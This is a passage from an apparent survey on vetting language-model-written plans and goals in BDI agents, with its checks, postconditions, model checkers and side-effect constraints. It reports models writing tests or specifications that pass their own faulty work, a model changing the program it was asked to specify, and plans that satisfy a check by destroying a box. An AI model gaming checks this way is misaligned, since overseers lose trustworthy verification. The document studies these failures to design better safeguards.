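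GPT-4o achieved the best result in both settings. It solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline when prompted to reason step by step, and 40% online. The online setting was no harder in principle, because an agent could have collected the full description with four queries, made a complete plan as in the offline setting, and then carried it out. But the agents inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions.

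The applicability test would catch most of the failures. Offline, 89% of the unsuccessful plans for solvable tasks contained an action that was inapplicable when the plan reached it. Depending on the prompting method, only 2.5% to 9% of all plans for these tasks could run to the end but missed the goal. Listing preconditions and effects may therefore be worth a BDI programmer's time even for goals that are hard to state formally. The proportions vary by model, though. When Flash-Lite answered without any special prompting, 45% of its plans could run to the end but only 25% reached the goal.

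The online experiments also included a critic, a second language-model call that received the same history as the agent and could veto its actions. On solvable tasks, inapplicable actions ended 66% of episodes with the critic and 67% without it. The critic mainly caused delay, since 15% of episodes with it ran out of permitted calls, compared with 0.6% without it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and his co-authors recommend a sound validator that blocks inapplicable actions before they run. They did not test whether agents would recover after being blocked.

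The models did worst on unsolvable tasks, which they recognised in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). More than half of the offline successes came from a single task in which the robot had no usable gripper. In the remaining episodes, the models attempted the task anyway, whereas they wrongly gave up on a solvable task only once in 1,440 episodes. A generative BDI agent with such a model would keep receiving plans for a goal it cannot reach. An effect check can reject each plan, but repeated rejections don't prove that the goal is impossible, so the programmer has to limit the number of attempts.

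Fifty tasks are a small sample, and the team ran each configuration once. No difference between prompting methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Bad plans in a growing library

An agent that keeps the plans it admits also keeps the check's mistakes. An invented calculation shows how quickly they add up. Suppose that 20% of the language model's proposals are bad, and that the check passes 5% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones. Of 1,000 proposals, it then admits 10 bad plans and 720 good ones. The share of bad plans among those admitted is

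10 / (10 + 720) ≈ 1.4%

The check has cut the proportion from one in five to about one in 73. If the admissions are independent, the chance of at least one bad plan among 50 is

1 − (1 − 10/730)⁵⁰ ≈ 50%

Suppose the agent sends the check's objections back to the language model and lets it revise rejected plans, and as a result 25% of the bad proposals end up in the library instead of 5%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the figure for good plans stays at 90%.

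| | 5% of bad plans pass | 25% of bad plans pass |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans among those admitted | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| Chance of at least one in 10 admissions | 13% | 49% |
| Chance of at least one in 50 admissions | 50% | 97% |

Even if revision got every good plan through, 5.9% of the admitted plans would be bad.

Feedback can have this effect because it describes why the plan failed the check, which may not be what is wrong with the plan. Suppose the check rejects the discard plan because `discard(X)` requires `waste(X)`. The language model could fix the plan properly by adding `waste(X)` to the plan's context. It could also insert `crush(X)` before the discarding step, which would satisfy the check but still destroy the box.

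Retrying without feedback can also increase the share of bad plans among those admitted when some goals are harder than others. If the language model writes a fresh plan each time and every goal is equally difficult, that share stays at 1.4% however often it tries. But the model writes more bad plans for harder goals, and each retry gives it another chance to have one admitted. If a goal is impossible, every plan is bad. If each bad plan has a 5% chance of being admitted, the chance that one gets in within 15 attempts is 54%. Kambhampati and colleagues allowed 15 rounds in their planning experiments.

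Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed the same pattern in computer code. They let language models write programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then ran the accepted programs through a much larger set. Weaker models had more wrong programs among those that passed, and in many cases a weak model could not match a strong model's first attempt, however many times it retried. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. If the penalty was greater than the benefit of a correct program, it was sometimes best not to use the weak model at all. A wrong plan rule stored in the library may do more harm than a single wrong answer, since the agent can reuse it for every later goal that fits.

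The assumption that errors are independent is the weakest part of the calculation. The 5% error rate reflects systematic errors, because a symbolic check gives the same result for the same plan every time. If the action model doesn't represent what happens to discarded objects, the check will admit every plan that discards an obstacle. A language model that often generates such plans could therefore fill the library with them, while one that never does would not reveal the flaw in the action model. In both cases, the average over many agents might still be 1.4%.

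## Checks whose criteria the language model wrote

An effect check can be strict only if its action model and goal are right, and in the checks described so far, a person wrote both. Some systems let the language model write them, or write the conditions that each step of its plan must meet. Who wrote a criterion is a separate question from whether a program or a language model applies it. In the vocabulary check, a program applies a table that the programmer wrote, while in NatBDI a language model applies contexts that a person wrote. The systems below mostly use a program to apply criteria that a language model wrote.

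### What a pass is worth

Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, distinguishes conformance, meaning the plan satisfies the checker's criterion, from fidelity, meaning the criterion expresses what the programmer wants. A sound checker never passes a plan that violates its criterion, so a pass establishes conformance but not fidelity. A program can often decide conformance, but no procedure can decide fidelity, because the original request is in prose.

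The value of a pass as evidence depends on how often good and bad plans pass:

odds of a good plan after a pass = odds before × P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad)

In the invented example of the growing library, good plans passed 18 times as often as bad ones, so a pass raised the odds that a plan was good from 4:1 to 72:1. If the model misunderstands a goal and writes both the plan and the criterion from that misunderstanding, bad plans pass as often as good ones, and a pass leaves the odds at 4:1 however sound the checker is.

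The discard plan is such a case. If the programmer asks the model for a plan to reach an object and for a condition that should hold afterwards, the model will probably propose `there_is(Obj, here)`, which the discard plan satisfies. A model that had considered whether anyone needed the box would have written a different plan, so the model that wrote this one has no reason to add `intact(X)` to the condition.

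The check can still catch a plan that fails to achieve the aim the model wrote for it, for instance because a step crashes or never produces its result, but not a mistake in the aim itself.

How much a shared source of error weakens a check is an empirical matter. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured something close to it with 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them wrong. Each language model saw the requirement and the program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal specification. A verifier then tested the program against it. The multipliers below follow from their counts:

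| Model | Correct programs that passed | Incorrect programs that passed | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 1.6 |

Passing the check was some evidence that a program was correct when GPT-5.5 wrote the specification, but little evidence when the smallest model did. When a wrong program passed GPT-5.5's specification, it was usually because the model had described what the faulty program did instead of the required behavior (27 cases). In 6 other cases, the specification was too weak. These models had seen the faulty program but had not written it. A model that writes both a faulty plan and the criterion for it has presumably already made the mistake that the criterion should catch.

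Shashank tested that harder case with three Claude models, which wrote code and tests for ten short requests and kept working until the tests passed. One request asked for a shop's checkout function with free shipping from $50 and a rule that adding items must never lower the charge. These rules contradict each other, because shipping brings the charge for $49.99 worth of goods to $54.98, and adding one more cent's worth lowers it to $50.00. All three models mentioned the contradiction in their replies, but each resolved it in its own way and wrote a suite of tests, between 134 and 745 of them, that matched its own choice. Across the ten requests, the models' own tests accepted all 33 violations. Shashank had planted a contradiction in every request, so some violation was unavoidable and the figure is not a normal error rate. But an independently written test suite would have failed on many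 of these programs, as the models' suites did when Shashank ran them on one another's checkout code.

### The Utah agent's postconditions

*A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes a BDI agent from the University of Utah that answers questions by searching the web, running shell commands and reading files. Its plans are written in English. Each plan has a type (which works much like a trigger), a list of context conditions, and steps that can run in parallel unless one depends on another. To choose a plan, the agent sends a language model its beliefs and the whole plan library in a single prompt. If no plan matches, the model writes a new one.

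Their running example is a question about the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge: at his record pace, how many thousand hours would he need to run to the Moon at its closest approach? The agent generated this plan:

| Step | Task | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Retrieve Kipchoge's pace in km/h | `ground_belief(denominator) is known` |
| S2 | Retrieve the Moon's minimum distance | `ground_belief(numerator) is known` |
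| S3 | Divide the distance by the pace | `ground_belief(raw_result) is known` |
| S4 | Round to the nearest 1,000 hours | `ground_belief(rounded_result) is known` |
| S5 | State the final answer | `ground_belief(final_answer) is known` |

A ground belief is a name with a stored value. The names are general so that the same plan can work for other questions, such as how many days a snail would take to cross the Sahara.

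The model writes the postconditions along with the plan. Its prompt explains how the agent will verify them and asks for conditions that are easy to check. After each step, a program tests the postcondition and ignores the step's own report of success. It uses the first of three methods that fits:

1. **Pattern matching.** If the condition has the form `ground_belief(X) is known`, the program looks for a belief named `X`. About 90% of postconditions have this form.
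2. **Prolog.** The language model translates the condition and the agent's beliefs into a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, and an interpreter evaluates it.
3. **Language model.** For anything else, a language model answers true or false.

Lawton and colleagues prefer the pattern match because it uses no tokens and a language model cannot hallucinate its result. Both reasons are correct for the match itself, but the step being checked also supplies the belief that is matched. When S1 stores 20.9 as `denominator`, it makes its own postcondition true, and storing any other number would do the same. The check therefore relies on the model more than it seems to, even though it ignores the step's report of success.

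A belief can be "known" without containing the information its name suggests. In the agent's printed analysis of the Moon question, the belief `target_entity` has the unit `km` and the value `earth_moon_distance`. The pattern match would accept this belief, although its value is a label rather than a distance.

Prolog could support a stronger test, for example that `denominator` lies between 10 and 30. But the model writes the condition, the facts and the rules, so the interpreter guarantees only that the conclusion follows from them. In practice the model rarely writes such a test, because the prompts steer it towards the simpler form. When it does, it often writes Prolog that the interpreter cannot evaluate.

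These checks happen after a step has run, so none is an admission check. Moving them earlier would not help much, since "is known" is a condition on a result that doesn't exist until the step runs. Before admission, a program could at most confirm that every step has a postcondition in one of the expected forms.

### A runner at the speed of light

In one run without stored plans, the agent began by searching for the speed of light in kilometres per hour instead of Kipchoge's pace. Its final answer was 0.0003561723 hours, while the expected answer was 17 (thousand hours). Lawton and colleagues describe this as an error of five orders of magnitude, which compares the bare numbers. When both answers are converted to hours, the error is nearly eight orders of magnitude.

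Dividing the Moon's average distance (384,400 km) by the distance light travels in an hour (about 1.079 billion km) gives 0.0003561723, so the agent seems to have stored the speed of light as the runner's pace and carried on calculating with it. If the step had the same kind of postcondition as S1 in the printed plan, the check would have passed because a value was known. This is an inference, since the Utah report does not give the postconditions or the verifier's results for that run.

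A programmer's rule that no runner exceeds 50 km/h would have stopped the plan after its first step. A range that the model wrote along with the plan would have helped only if the model had confused light with a runner in the search but not in the range.

The pattern match can also reject correct results. Lawton and colleagues list a failure in which a step reports success but the verifier finds no belief under the expected name, usually because the model used two names for the same thing. For example, a verifier that expects `denominator` would reject a correct pace stored as `runner_speed`, even though it would accept the speed of light stored as `denominator`.

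Replanning adds another weakness. After a failed step, the agent looks for another plan but keeps the beliefs it has collected. If a wrong `numerator` is among them, the postcondition "`numerator` is known" is already true when the next plan starts, so a step that fetched nothing would presumably pass the check.

### A library that the model revises

Lawton and colleagues tested the agent on 53 of the easiest questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching, calculating and using tools. The language model was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

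| Run | Plans at the start | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0 | 5 of 53 (9.4%) |
| Single attempt, seeded library | 52 | 5 of 53 (9.4%) |
| Up to three rounds | 0 | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

People get about 95% of these questions right. Lawton and colleagues attribute the agent's errors to unreliable web searches and to its tendency to search the web for information that was in a local file. They do not consider its accuracy a fair measure of the BDI design. The accuracy also can't be used to measure the effect of the postconditions, because every run included them.

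The differences between the runs are also too small to interpret. The agent answered six questions correctly in the first of the three rounds, one in the second and none in the third. The first round and the unseeded single attempt both started with an empty library, but the first round produced one more correct answer, which is as large as the gain from both later rounds combined. The later rounds also had an advantage that an agent in ordinary use lacks, because the benchmark's answers determined which questions the agent had got wrong.

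By default, the language model reviews the library after every three completed intentions. It decides whether to keep, refine or remove each plan based on what happened in the recent intentions and how often each plan has been used, succeeded and failed. Refining can change a plan's context or steps. The review prompt also explains the three verification methods so that the model can improve inadequate postconditions. The model can therefore revise both its own plans and the criteria for checking them.

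Lawton and colleagues expect the library to converge on reliable plans, but whether it does depends on what counts as success. The agent normally treats an intention as satisfied once `final_answer` is known, and it also stops as soon as a step outputs a final answer. By that standard, the speed-of-light run succeeded. If the statistics count success the same way, the review would tend to keep that run's plan.

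The agent saves its library to a file that a new agent can load. The 52 plans in the seeded run came from the three-round run this way, and Lawton and colleagues describe no check between the file and the new library. Seeding helped with the Moon question. The seeded agent looked up the runner's pace and the Moon's minimum distance and arrived at 16.95, although the benchmark marked this wrong because it was not rounded to 17. But a bad plan would be loaded with its postconditions too, so the new agent would be no better able to notice the fault than the old one.

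The Utah project has proposed a policy layer that would check consistency before the agent commits to an intention, and points where a person must approve the agent's actions. Either could add a criterion from outside the model, but the team has not built them yet.

### Translating a plan for a model checker

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, by Keshav Ramani and others at J.P. Morgan, the model translates criteria that someone else supplied in English, whereas the Utah agent's model writes its own. The English text comes from PlanBench, a set of planning problems with known answers, and includes the goal, a plan and a description of the actions.

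The language model turns each fact into a true-or-false variable and each action into a transition with conditions and effects. A variable called `stage` makes the actions happen in the plan's order. The goal becomes a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of states: `F p` means that `p` is true at some point, and `G p` that it is always true. The model checker NuSMV then looks for a violation. Ramani and his co-authors compared the results with those they got by simply asking the language model whether the plan was valid:

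| Method | No usable result | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 80.4% | 80.0% |

The F1 score combines precision (the share of accepted plans that are valid) with recall (the share of valid plans that are accepted). The calculations leave out cases with no usable result. If each of those counted as an error, GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV would be about 89%.

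Both language models gave more accurate verdicts without the model checker. NuSMV's reasoning is far more reliable than a language model's, but here the translation introduced more errors than the reasoning removed. A formal model still has other advantages, since a person can inspect it and NuSMV can produce a specific counterexample.

Ramani's team found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan. The paper's use of `F goal` to express the goal could also cause errors, because this formula is true if the goal holds at some point, whereas a valid plan must end with the goal true. A plan that took the grid robot home and then away again would satisfy `F at_home`.

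The discard plan also satisfies it, but would violate `G intact(box)`. A faithful translator would write `G intact(box)` only if the English description mentioned the box's condition.

### A person reviews the rules

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) has the user check the translated rules before they reach the model checker. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as escorting members of a family to a counselling room without leaving certain pairs alone together. GPT-4 writes a plan and, separately, extracts the rules that the plan must follow. It fits each rule to a template, translates it into LTL and then into code for the model checker PRISM, and translates it back into English. The user ticks the rules that are right and asks for new versions of the others. Only ticked rules go to the model checker, which reports any violations to the user and to GPT-4. GPT-4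 then tries again, up to three attempts in all.

This changes who is responsible for the criterion. GPT-4 still drafts it, but someone who knows what the request meant can reject a rule that misrepresents it. In a study with 12 people, Lee and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked some of its parts. Without the reviewable rules, participants rated plan quality, usefulness and satisfaction significantly lower, and five gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they could not correct it. People can evidently notice some bad rules, but the ratings measure participants' opinions of the plans, not how many plans were correct.

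The review leaves three gaps, one of which is the plan's translation into PRISM code. GPT-4 also writes this translation, and Lee and colleagues don't describe any review of it, so PRISM may check a wrong version of the plan against correct rules.

The user also reads English, while PRISM uses the formula. One example in VeriPlan's template is a rule that a robot keeps cleaning until it has finished or its battery has died. The printed formula is

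```
G (robotCleaning U (cleaningComplete ∨ ¬robotBatteryDead))
```

where `U` means "until". The negation sign is a mistake. As printed, the rule lets the robot stop when its battery is *not* dead, so a robot with a working battery can satisfy it without ever cleaning. Someone who read only the English sentence beside it would approve the rule. The researchers wrote this example themselves, so a human author is no guarantee of a correct criterion. The advantage of an independent author is that their mistakes are less likely to coincide with the plan's.

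Finally, users can weaken a rule with a slider. PRISM then checks only a sample of the rules, which is less likely to include the weaker ones. One participant set the rule against family members travelling unescorted to 70%, although it was a hospital safety protocol in the scenario. A BDI programmer could allow sliders for preferences and fix the safety rules at 100%.

### Errors that still parse

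Several projects measured translation errors in 2026. In *LTLGuard* (2026), the best configuration for a model with 12 billion parameters produced valid LTL syntax in 92.8% of cases and the correct meaning in 67.1%. More than a quarter of the formulas that parsed had the wrong meaning. Larger models probably do better, but a parser cannot detect errors in meaning.

The kinds of error matter as much as their number. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies the faults in a set of failed translations. The most common fault was leaving out part of the requirement (32 instances). Another 23 could make the formula true even when the requirement was violated, and only 2 were syntax errors.

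A check is easier to pass when its criteria omit a requirement. One programming problem in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) asked for the best rectangle according to a formula. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that required only a possible rectangle, so a program that returned any possible rectangle would pass. Similarly, a specification for the grid robot might require it to reach home but omit what must be preserved on the way.

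*Spec-Harness* (2026) examined 14,934 generated specifications that had already passed a verifier. In 25.7% of them, the model had written no postcondition or had changed the program it was supposed to specify. Only 65.2% passed at least three quarters of the tests of postcondition correctness. Because a model can change what it is asked to specify, an admission check should confirm that the plan it verified is identical to the one entering the library, which takes a single text comparison.

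### Model-written action models

BDI programmers seldom write action models, but a language model can generate one from the descriptions of the actions. The effect check then tests the plan against this generated action model, which may not match what the actions really do.

Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, measured how often that idea is wrong. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash English descriptions of 106 planning problems, without the actions' preconditions and effects, and had it write the PDDL. A classical planner searched for a plan, and a simulator that the language model had no access to ran the result. In one version of the system, the planner found plans for 101 problems, and 28 of these plans failed in the simulator. A typical fault was an action model that let a robot arm take a ring from underneath another ring. VAL would have approved all 28 plans if it had used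 the same generated PDDL as the planner. (A few of the failures may have come from the step that converts plans into the simulator's format, which went wrong in about 2% of cases when tested separately.)

The full system adds a critic, another call to a language model. It receives the English description and the plan but never the PDDL, so that the formal model cannot mislead it. With the critic, only 9 plans failed and the number of solved problems rose from 73 to 95, but success on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle fell from 85% to 75%. Laule and colleagues ran each version once, so a difference of that size may be due to chance.

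Known plans provide another outside test. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) takes plans that work in the true action model and uses VAL to check them against the generated one. Each failure produces a message about an inapplicable action or a missed goal, which the language model can use to correct the generated action model. But plans that work can only reveal that the generated action model is too strict in some respect or lacks an effect. If it omits the precondition that `move` requires a free cell, every working plan will still pass.

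To find that error, the programmer also needs plans that must fail, such as walking into an obstacle. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) gave language models both kinds of plan and asked them to repair faulty PDDL. In the best setting, the repaired PDDL passed 92% of the tests on average, so the agent should rerun the tests itself after a repair and refuse an action model that fails any of them. Rerunning them takes little time, and the result depends on the programmer's examples instead of the language model's judgement.

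### Restoring an independent criterion

The most secure option is a fixed specification that the programmer writes before any plan exists and that no generated rule can change. An example is the earlier requirement that all non-waste objects stay intact. Such a specification also covers destructive plans that nobody foresaw, but it protects only what the programmer thought of.

Having a person review every plan would slow down an agent that otherwise waits a second or two for the language model. Reviewing one criterion per goal takes less effort. The model could draft a condition for `reach(Obj)` from the programmer's description, the programmer would correct it once, and every later plan for `reach` would have to satisfy the approved version. The model would have to draft the condition before generating any plans, so that it could not fit the condition to a plan it had already generated.

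Without a person to check the criteria, a designer can at least separate the calls to the model. In *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026), one model translates a specification back into English without seeing the requirement, so it cannot use the requirement to fill gaps in the specification. Another model then compares the translation with the requirement. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses back-translation to score each formula and withholds formulas whose score misses a calibrated threshold. An agent could similarly leave a plan out of its library when the plan's criterion is doubtful.

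Separate model calls can still produce the same mistake. In his hardware experiments, Shashank had two isolated instances of a model formalise the same requirements. They disagreed 45 times, and every disagreement involved a real error. In 2 of the 11 cases where they agreed, both were wrong. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to ask a person to check, but agreement is weaker evidence that the formalisation is correct. In nine of the ten coding tasks, the three Claude models resolved the planted contradiction the same way. Models from different developers might differ more often, but Shashank did not test any.

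A program can also test whether a criterion is too weak, even with no record of what the programmer wanted. Shashank's method makes small changes to a hardware design and records the changes that no property detects. Applied to the Moon question, it would replace 20.9 with other numbers and show that "`denominator` is known" accepts all of them. An agent could reject such postconditions and request stricter ones. But if the model then wrote a condition requiring a value within 1% of the speed of light, that condition would reject nearly every altered number and still accept the wrong one.

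## When the language model proposes goals

An effect check tests whether a plan reaches its goal, so the goal is also a criterion for vetting the plan. In most of the systems so far, the goal came from a person or from the running program, and the language model wrote the plan. In some other designs, the language model proposes the goal and a classical planner works out the steps. This prevents the language model from writing a bad step, but the planner may reach the goal by any means that the action model allows.

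### Choosing, dividing and inventing

A language model can choose a goal from a list, divide a given goal into subgoals, or invent a goal that nobody listed or asked for.

In *POSIM* (2026), a simulation of social-media users, the language model chooses from a set of possible motivations that the designers wrote for each type of user, and rates each one it selects from "very low" to "very high". In *Inspire or Predict?* (2025), one method divides a goal by having the model predict an intermediate state, which a planner then tries to reach. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that can in principle express its next goal in any sentence, but designers often restrict it to valid and executable instructions, which makes inventing a goal similar to choosing one from a list.

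| | Membership | Achievability | Consistency with goals already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | The goal is on the list or it is not | A program can remove unachievable goals before the model sees the list | A program can remove conflicting goals the same way |
| Dividing | A program can check only that the planner knows the names | A planner can test the subgoals separately or together | The subgoals may also conflict with one another |
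| Inventing | As for dividing | A planner can test the goal only if the model states it in facts the planner knows | The same restriction applies |

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues) defines a goal as achievable if some sequence of the agent's actions leads from the current state to one where the goal is true. Finding a plan proves that the goal is achievable, but failing to find one proves that it is unachievable only if the search was exhaustive.

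In a BDI program, a goal's name alone doesn't provide enough information to test the goal. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, by Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, proposes writing a goal as `Goal(s, P, f)`, where `s` is the condition to bring about, `P` is the set of plans for achieving it, and `f` is the condition under which the agent gives up. Without `s`, a program cannot tell whether a goal is impossible or interferes with another.

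Consistency is harder to define. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* gives the usual rule that desires may conflict but adopted intentions must not. But a robot that can't be at home and at a charging station at the same time can still visit one after the other. Winikoff and colleagues note that the agent language GOAL permits such pairs of goals for this reason. A more useful test is whether the plan for one goal leaves the other achievable. If it doesn't, Klassen and colleagues call the result a "goal side effect". The agent can run this test only after the planner has produced a plan.

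An invented goal can pass every test in the table and still be unwelcome. Suppose the model proposes that every cell of the grid should be free of objects. The planner can represent the fact `free(D)`, the robot can achieve the goal by discarding everything, and an empty grid doesn't stop it from getting home. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) places "adoption filters", such as human approval and feasibility checks, between a candidate goal and an intention. Of these two, only human approval would catch this goal, because the goal is feasible.

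### A firefighter that chooses from a list

*LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir, 2025) presents an agent for simulations that train firefighters. In the test scene, a person called Peter is inside a burning car, with a fire extinguisher and a safe zone nearby. The researchers wrote five general goals: do nothing, save someone, put out a fire, heal someone, and call the firefighters. Each general goal includes a test of when it applies, an English phrase for the language model, and a condition for the planner. For example, while Peter is in danger, "save someone" produces the phrase "Take Peter out of the fire" and the condition that Peter is inside the safe zone.

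The agent repeats these steps:

1. An interface, which is an ordinary program, reads the state of the simulation and generates every specific goal that applies.
2. It adds new perceptions to a list in English and updates the planning problem.
3. If there is a new perception, the language model receives the agent's role and priorities, the perceptions and the possible goals, and picks a goal.
4. If the goal or the planning problem has changed, the planner Fast Downward makes a new plan.
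5. The interface sends the next action to the simulation.

In a simplified scene where the goal was to put out the fire, the planner's steps were to walk to the extinguisher, take it, walk back and use it. The language model had no part in choosing these steps.

In one printed exchange, the model was supposed to return the number of its choice but returned a paragraph instead. The paragraph chose option 1, saving the person, and mentioned a burning building that was not in the prompt. This invented detail did no harm because only the choice reaches the planner. But the program has to extract that choice from prose, and a cautious program would keep the current goal if the reply didn't clearly select one option.

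The phrase and the condition are hand-written separately, so the model could select one goal while the planner plans for another. They already differ slightly in Peter's case, since he could be out of the fire without being in the safe zone. A membership test would not detect a mismatch, but with five general goals, a programmer can compare each phrase with its condition in a few minutes.

A goal can also pass the test for when it applies even though the agent can't achieve it. "Heal someone" requires an injured person, but not a way to heal them. Running the planner on every option before the model chooses would catch such goals. This might add little delay here, as Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir describe the planner's response as immediate, whereas the language model took about half a second.

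They tried the agent in nine scenarios with a small Mistral model: five with a single agent, three with two agents and one with four. The agents differed only in a short description of their role and priorities. All of them tried to rescue Peter or otherwise help. A firefighter told to put saving people first always did so, while one told to put the fire first usually did but sometimes rescued Peter instead. The paramedic and a bystander also favoured the rescue despite their instructions, and the bystander became cautious only after the researchers wrote a much stricter description. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir attribute this to "common sense" that the model acquired in training. They report no counts of runs, so the results show that the model sometimes departed from its instructed priorities, but not how often.

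### Subgoals and costs in PlanCollabNL

*PlanCollabNL* (Izquierdo-Badiola, Canal and colleagues) gives the model more influence. A person tells a robot that the two of them should tidy the kitchen, and may mention having back pain. GPT-3 divides the goal into subgoals, each with an object, a predicate and a location, such as `spoon, stored, drawer`. A program discards any subgoal that uses a name missing from the planning domain. For instance, it would drop `fork, washed, sink` because the domain has no predicate `washed`. The model then checks the remaining subgoals one at a time and removes those that make no sense or don't contribute to the goal.

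Their kitchen had 27 objects, 17 locations and five kinds of task, so the name check permits 27 × 17 × 5 = 2,295 subgoals. This set is closed, but it is too large for anyone to have approved each subgoal. One of them is cooking the sponge on the hob. A type check would not exclude it either, because the domain has a single type for all objects. A programmer could add a type for food, which would leave the model less to filter.

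Once the program had checked the names, the planner found a plan for all 114 test goals. At that stage 89% of the subgoals were correct, and 1% of the plans were unusable because they involved actions such as cleaning the sink with a bowl. After the model's own filtering, every plan was usable and 94% of the subgoals were correct, but the subgoals covered only 84% of those the researchers expected. A valid plan could therefore do less than the person had asked for, and the planner could not detect this because it receives the subgoals but not the original request.

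The model also selects which subgoals to favour or disfavour for each agent. A program turns these selections into scores, such as 100 for the robot to store the fork in the drawer, and the planner searches for a plan with a low total score. In 112 tests, the model found the right subgoals to favour in 84% of cases and to disfavour in 86%. These averages overstate how well it identifies subgoals, because many cases had none to find, and the model got over 96% of those right. When there were subgoals to find, it succeeded in 71% to 77% of cases.

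Even a correct cost only expresses a preference. If the robot can't get wet and the person has back pain, mopping the floor has a high cost for both, but the planner will still assign it to one of them. To prevent this, a programmer would have to add a precondition to the planning domain, which the language model cannot change.

### What the division of labour secures

Both designs produce executable plans if the action model is accurate. If the interface accepts only goals from its own list, they also limit which goals the agent can pursue. Whatever the language model replies, the planner receives a goal that the programmer's code could have generated. The programmer can review those goals before the agent runs, which isn't possible with plan rules that a language model hasn't written yet.

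This second benefit doesn't depend on language models being bad at planning, because a model that plans perfectly could still plan for a goal nobody wanted. Corrêa and colleagues found that the best models now rival classical planners on some tasks, which weakens the case for leaving the steps to a planner.

A BDI agent could divide the work the same way without adding anything to its plan library. The model would choose among goals that the agent already has rules for, or the planner would supply a plan that the agent uses once and discards. If the agent stores the plan for reuse, as Meneguzzi and Luck's agent does, the plan needs the same admission checks as any other.

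### Poor choices from the list

"Do nothing" is one of the firefighter's general goals. If the model picks it while Peter is in the burning car, the choice passes all three tests because the goal is on the list, an empty plan achieves it, and it conflicts with no other goal.

The programmer could have the interface offer only rescue goals while someone is in danger. Each such rule takes a decision away from the model, and with enough of them the programmer has rebuilt the hand-written decision structure the design was meant to replace. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir suggest a compromise for future work, a decision tree in which only some branches end in a call to the model. The programmer could then fix the choice for emergencies and leave other choices to the model.

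In the tests, the model departed from its instructions to save someone. Most people would welcome that, but less so if the fire were about to reach a fuel tank and the programmer had given the fire priority for that reason. A larger model would probably follow the programmer's priorities more closely, but the membership test would not enforce them.

### Harmful means to an acceptable goal

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagine a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. The goal is reasonable, and all the harm comes from how the agent achieves it.

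The grid robot can do the same. Suppose that a wall with two gaps separates it from home. The nearer gap is directly north of the robot, with home just beyond it, but a box stands in the gap. The other gap is three cells further east. Because the robot can also move diagonally, it can reach that gap in three moves and home in three more. The interface offers `reach(home)` and `wait`, and the language model sensibly picks `reach(home)`. If every action costs 1, the planner compares these plans:

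| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| `discard(box); move(north); move(north)` | 3 |
| Six moves through the other gap | 6 |

The planner returns the discard plan, although the model's output never mentioned the box. If the programmer raises the cost of `discard` to 100, the robot takes the detour. If something immovable also blocks the second gap, the discard plan is the only one left, so the planner returns it whatever its cost. In PlanCollabNL's scheme, only actions that directly achieve a subgoal have a cost. Moving and discarding would both be intermediate steps with no cost here, so the planner would not favor the detour.

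A constraint that overrides the goal is stronger than a cost. Weld and Etzioni call theirs `dont-disturb`: if a statement is true at the start, it must stay true after every step. For the robot, the programmer could write

```
dont-disturb(intact(X) or waste(X))
```

The planner must then take the detour, or reject the goal if there is none. It may also look for a way to make the forbidden step permissible. In the disk example, it could archive a file on tape before deleting it. Similarly, the robot might again crush the box into waste, which a second constraint, `dont-disturb(not waste(X))`, would prevent. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) presents search methods for a similar problem, in which a given condition must be false throughout the plan. Its planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition.

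Costs and constraints only cover harms that someone has thought of. Klassen and colleagues point out that hand-written planning domains often lack the symbols to represent side effects. One of their remedies is to prefer the plan that changes the fewest facts beyond those in the goal. The discard plan changes three: the robot has left its cell, the box is gone and the gap is free. The detour changes only the first, so the planner would choose it even if nobody had marked discarding as harmful. But this method counts all facts equally, so breaking a vase could count for less than moving two chairs. The method also permits the discard plan when there is no alternative.

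They also propose counting the goals that a plan puts out of reach, including those of other agents. In their example, a robot truck that drives straight to a factory leaves a trail of oil that puts three goals out of reach for a beaver and a raccoon. A plan that cleans up some of the oil puts only one out of reach. The planner needs a list of these goals, so for the grid robot someone would have to record that a person may come back for the box.

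### Harmless subgoals with a harmful sum

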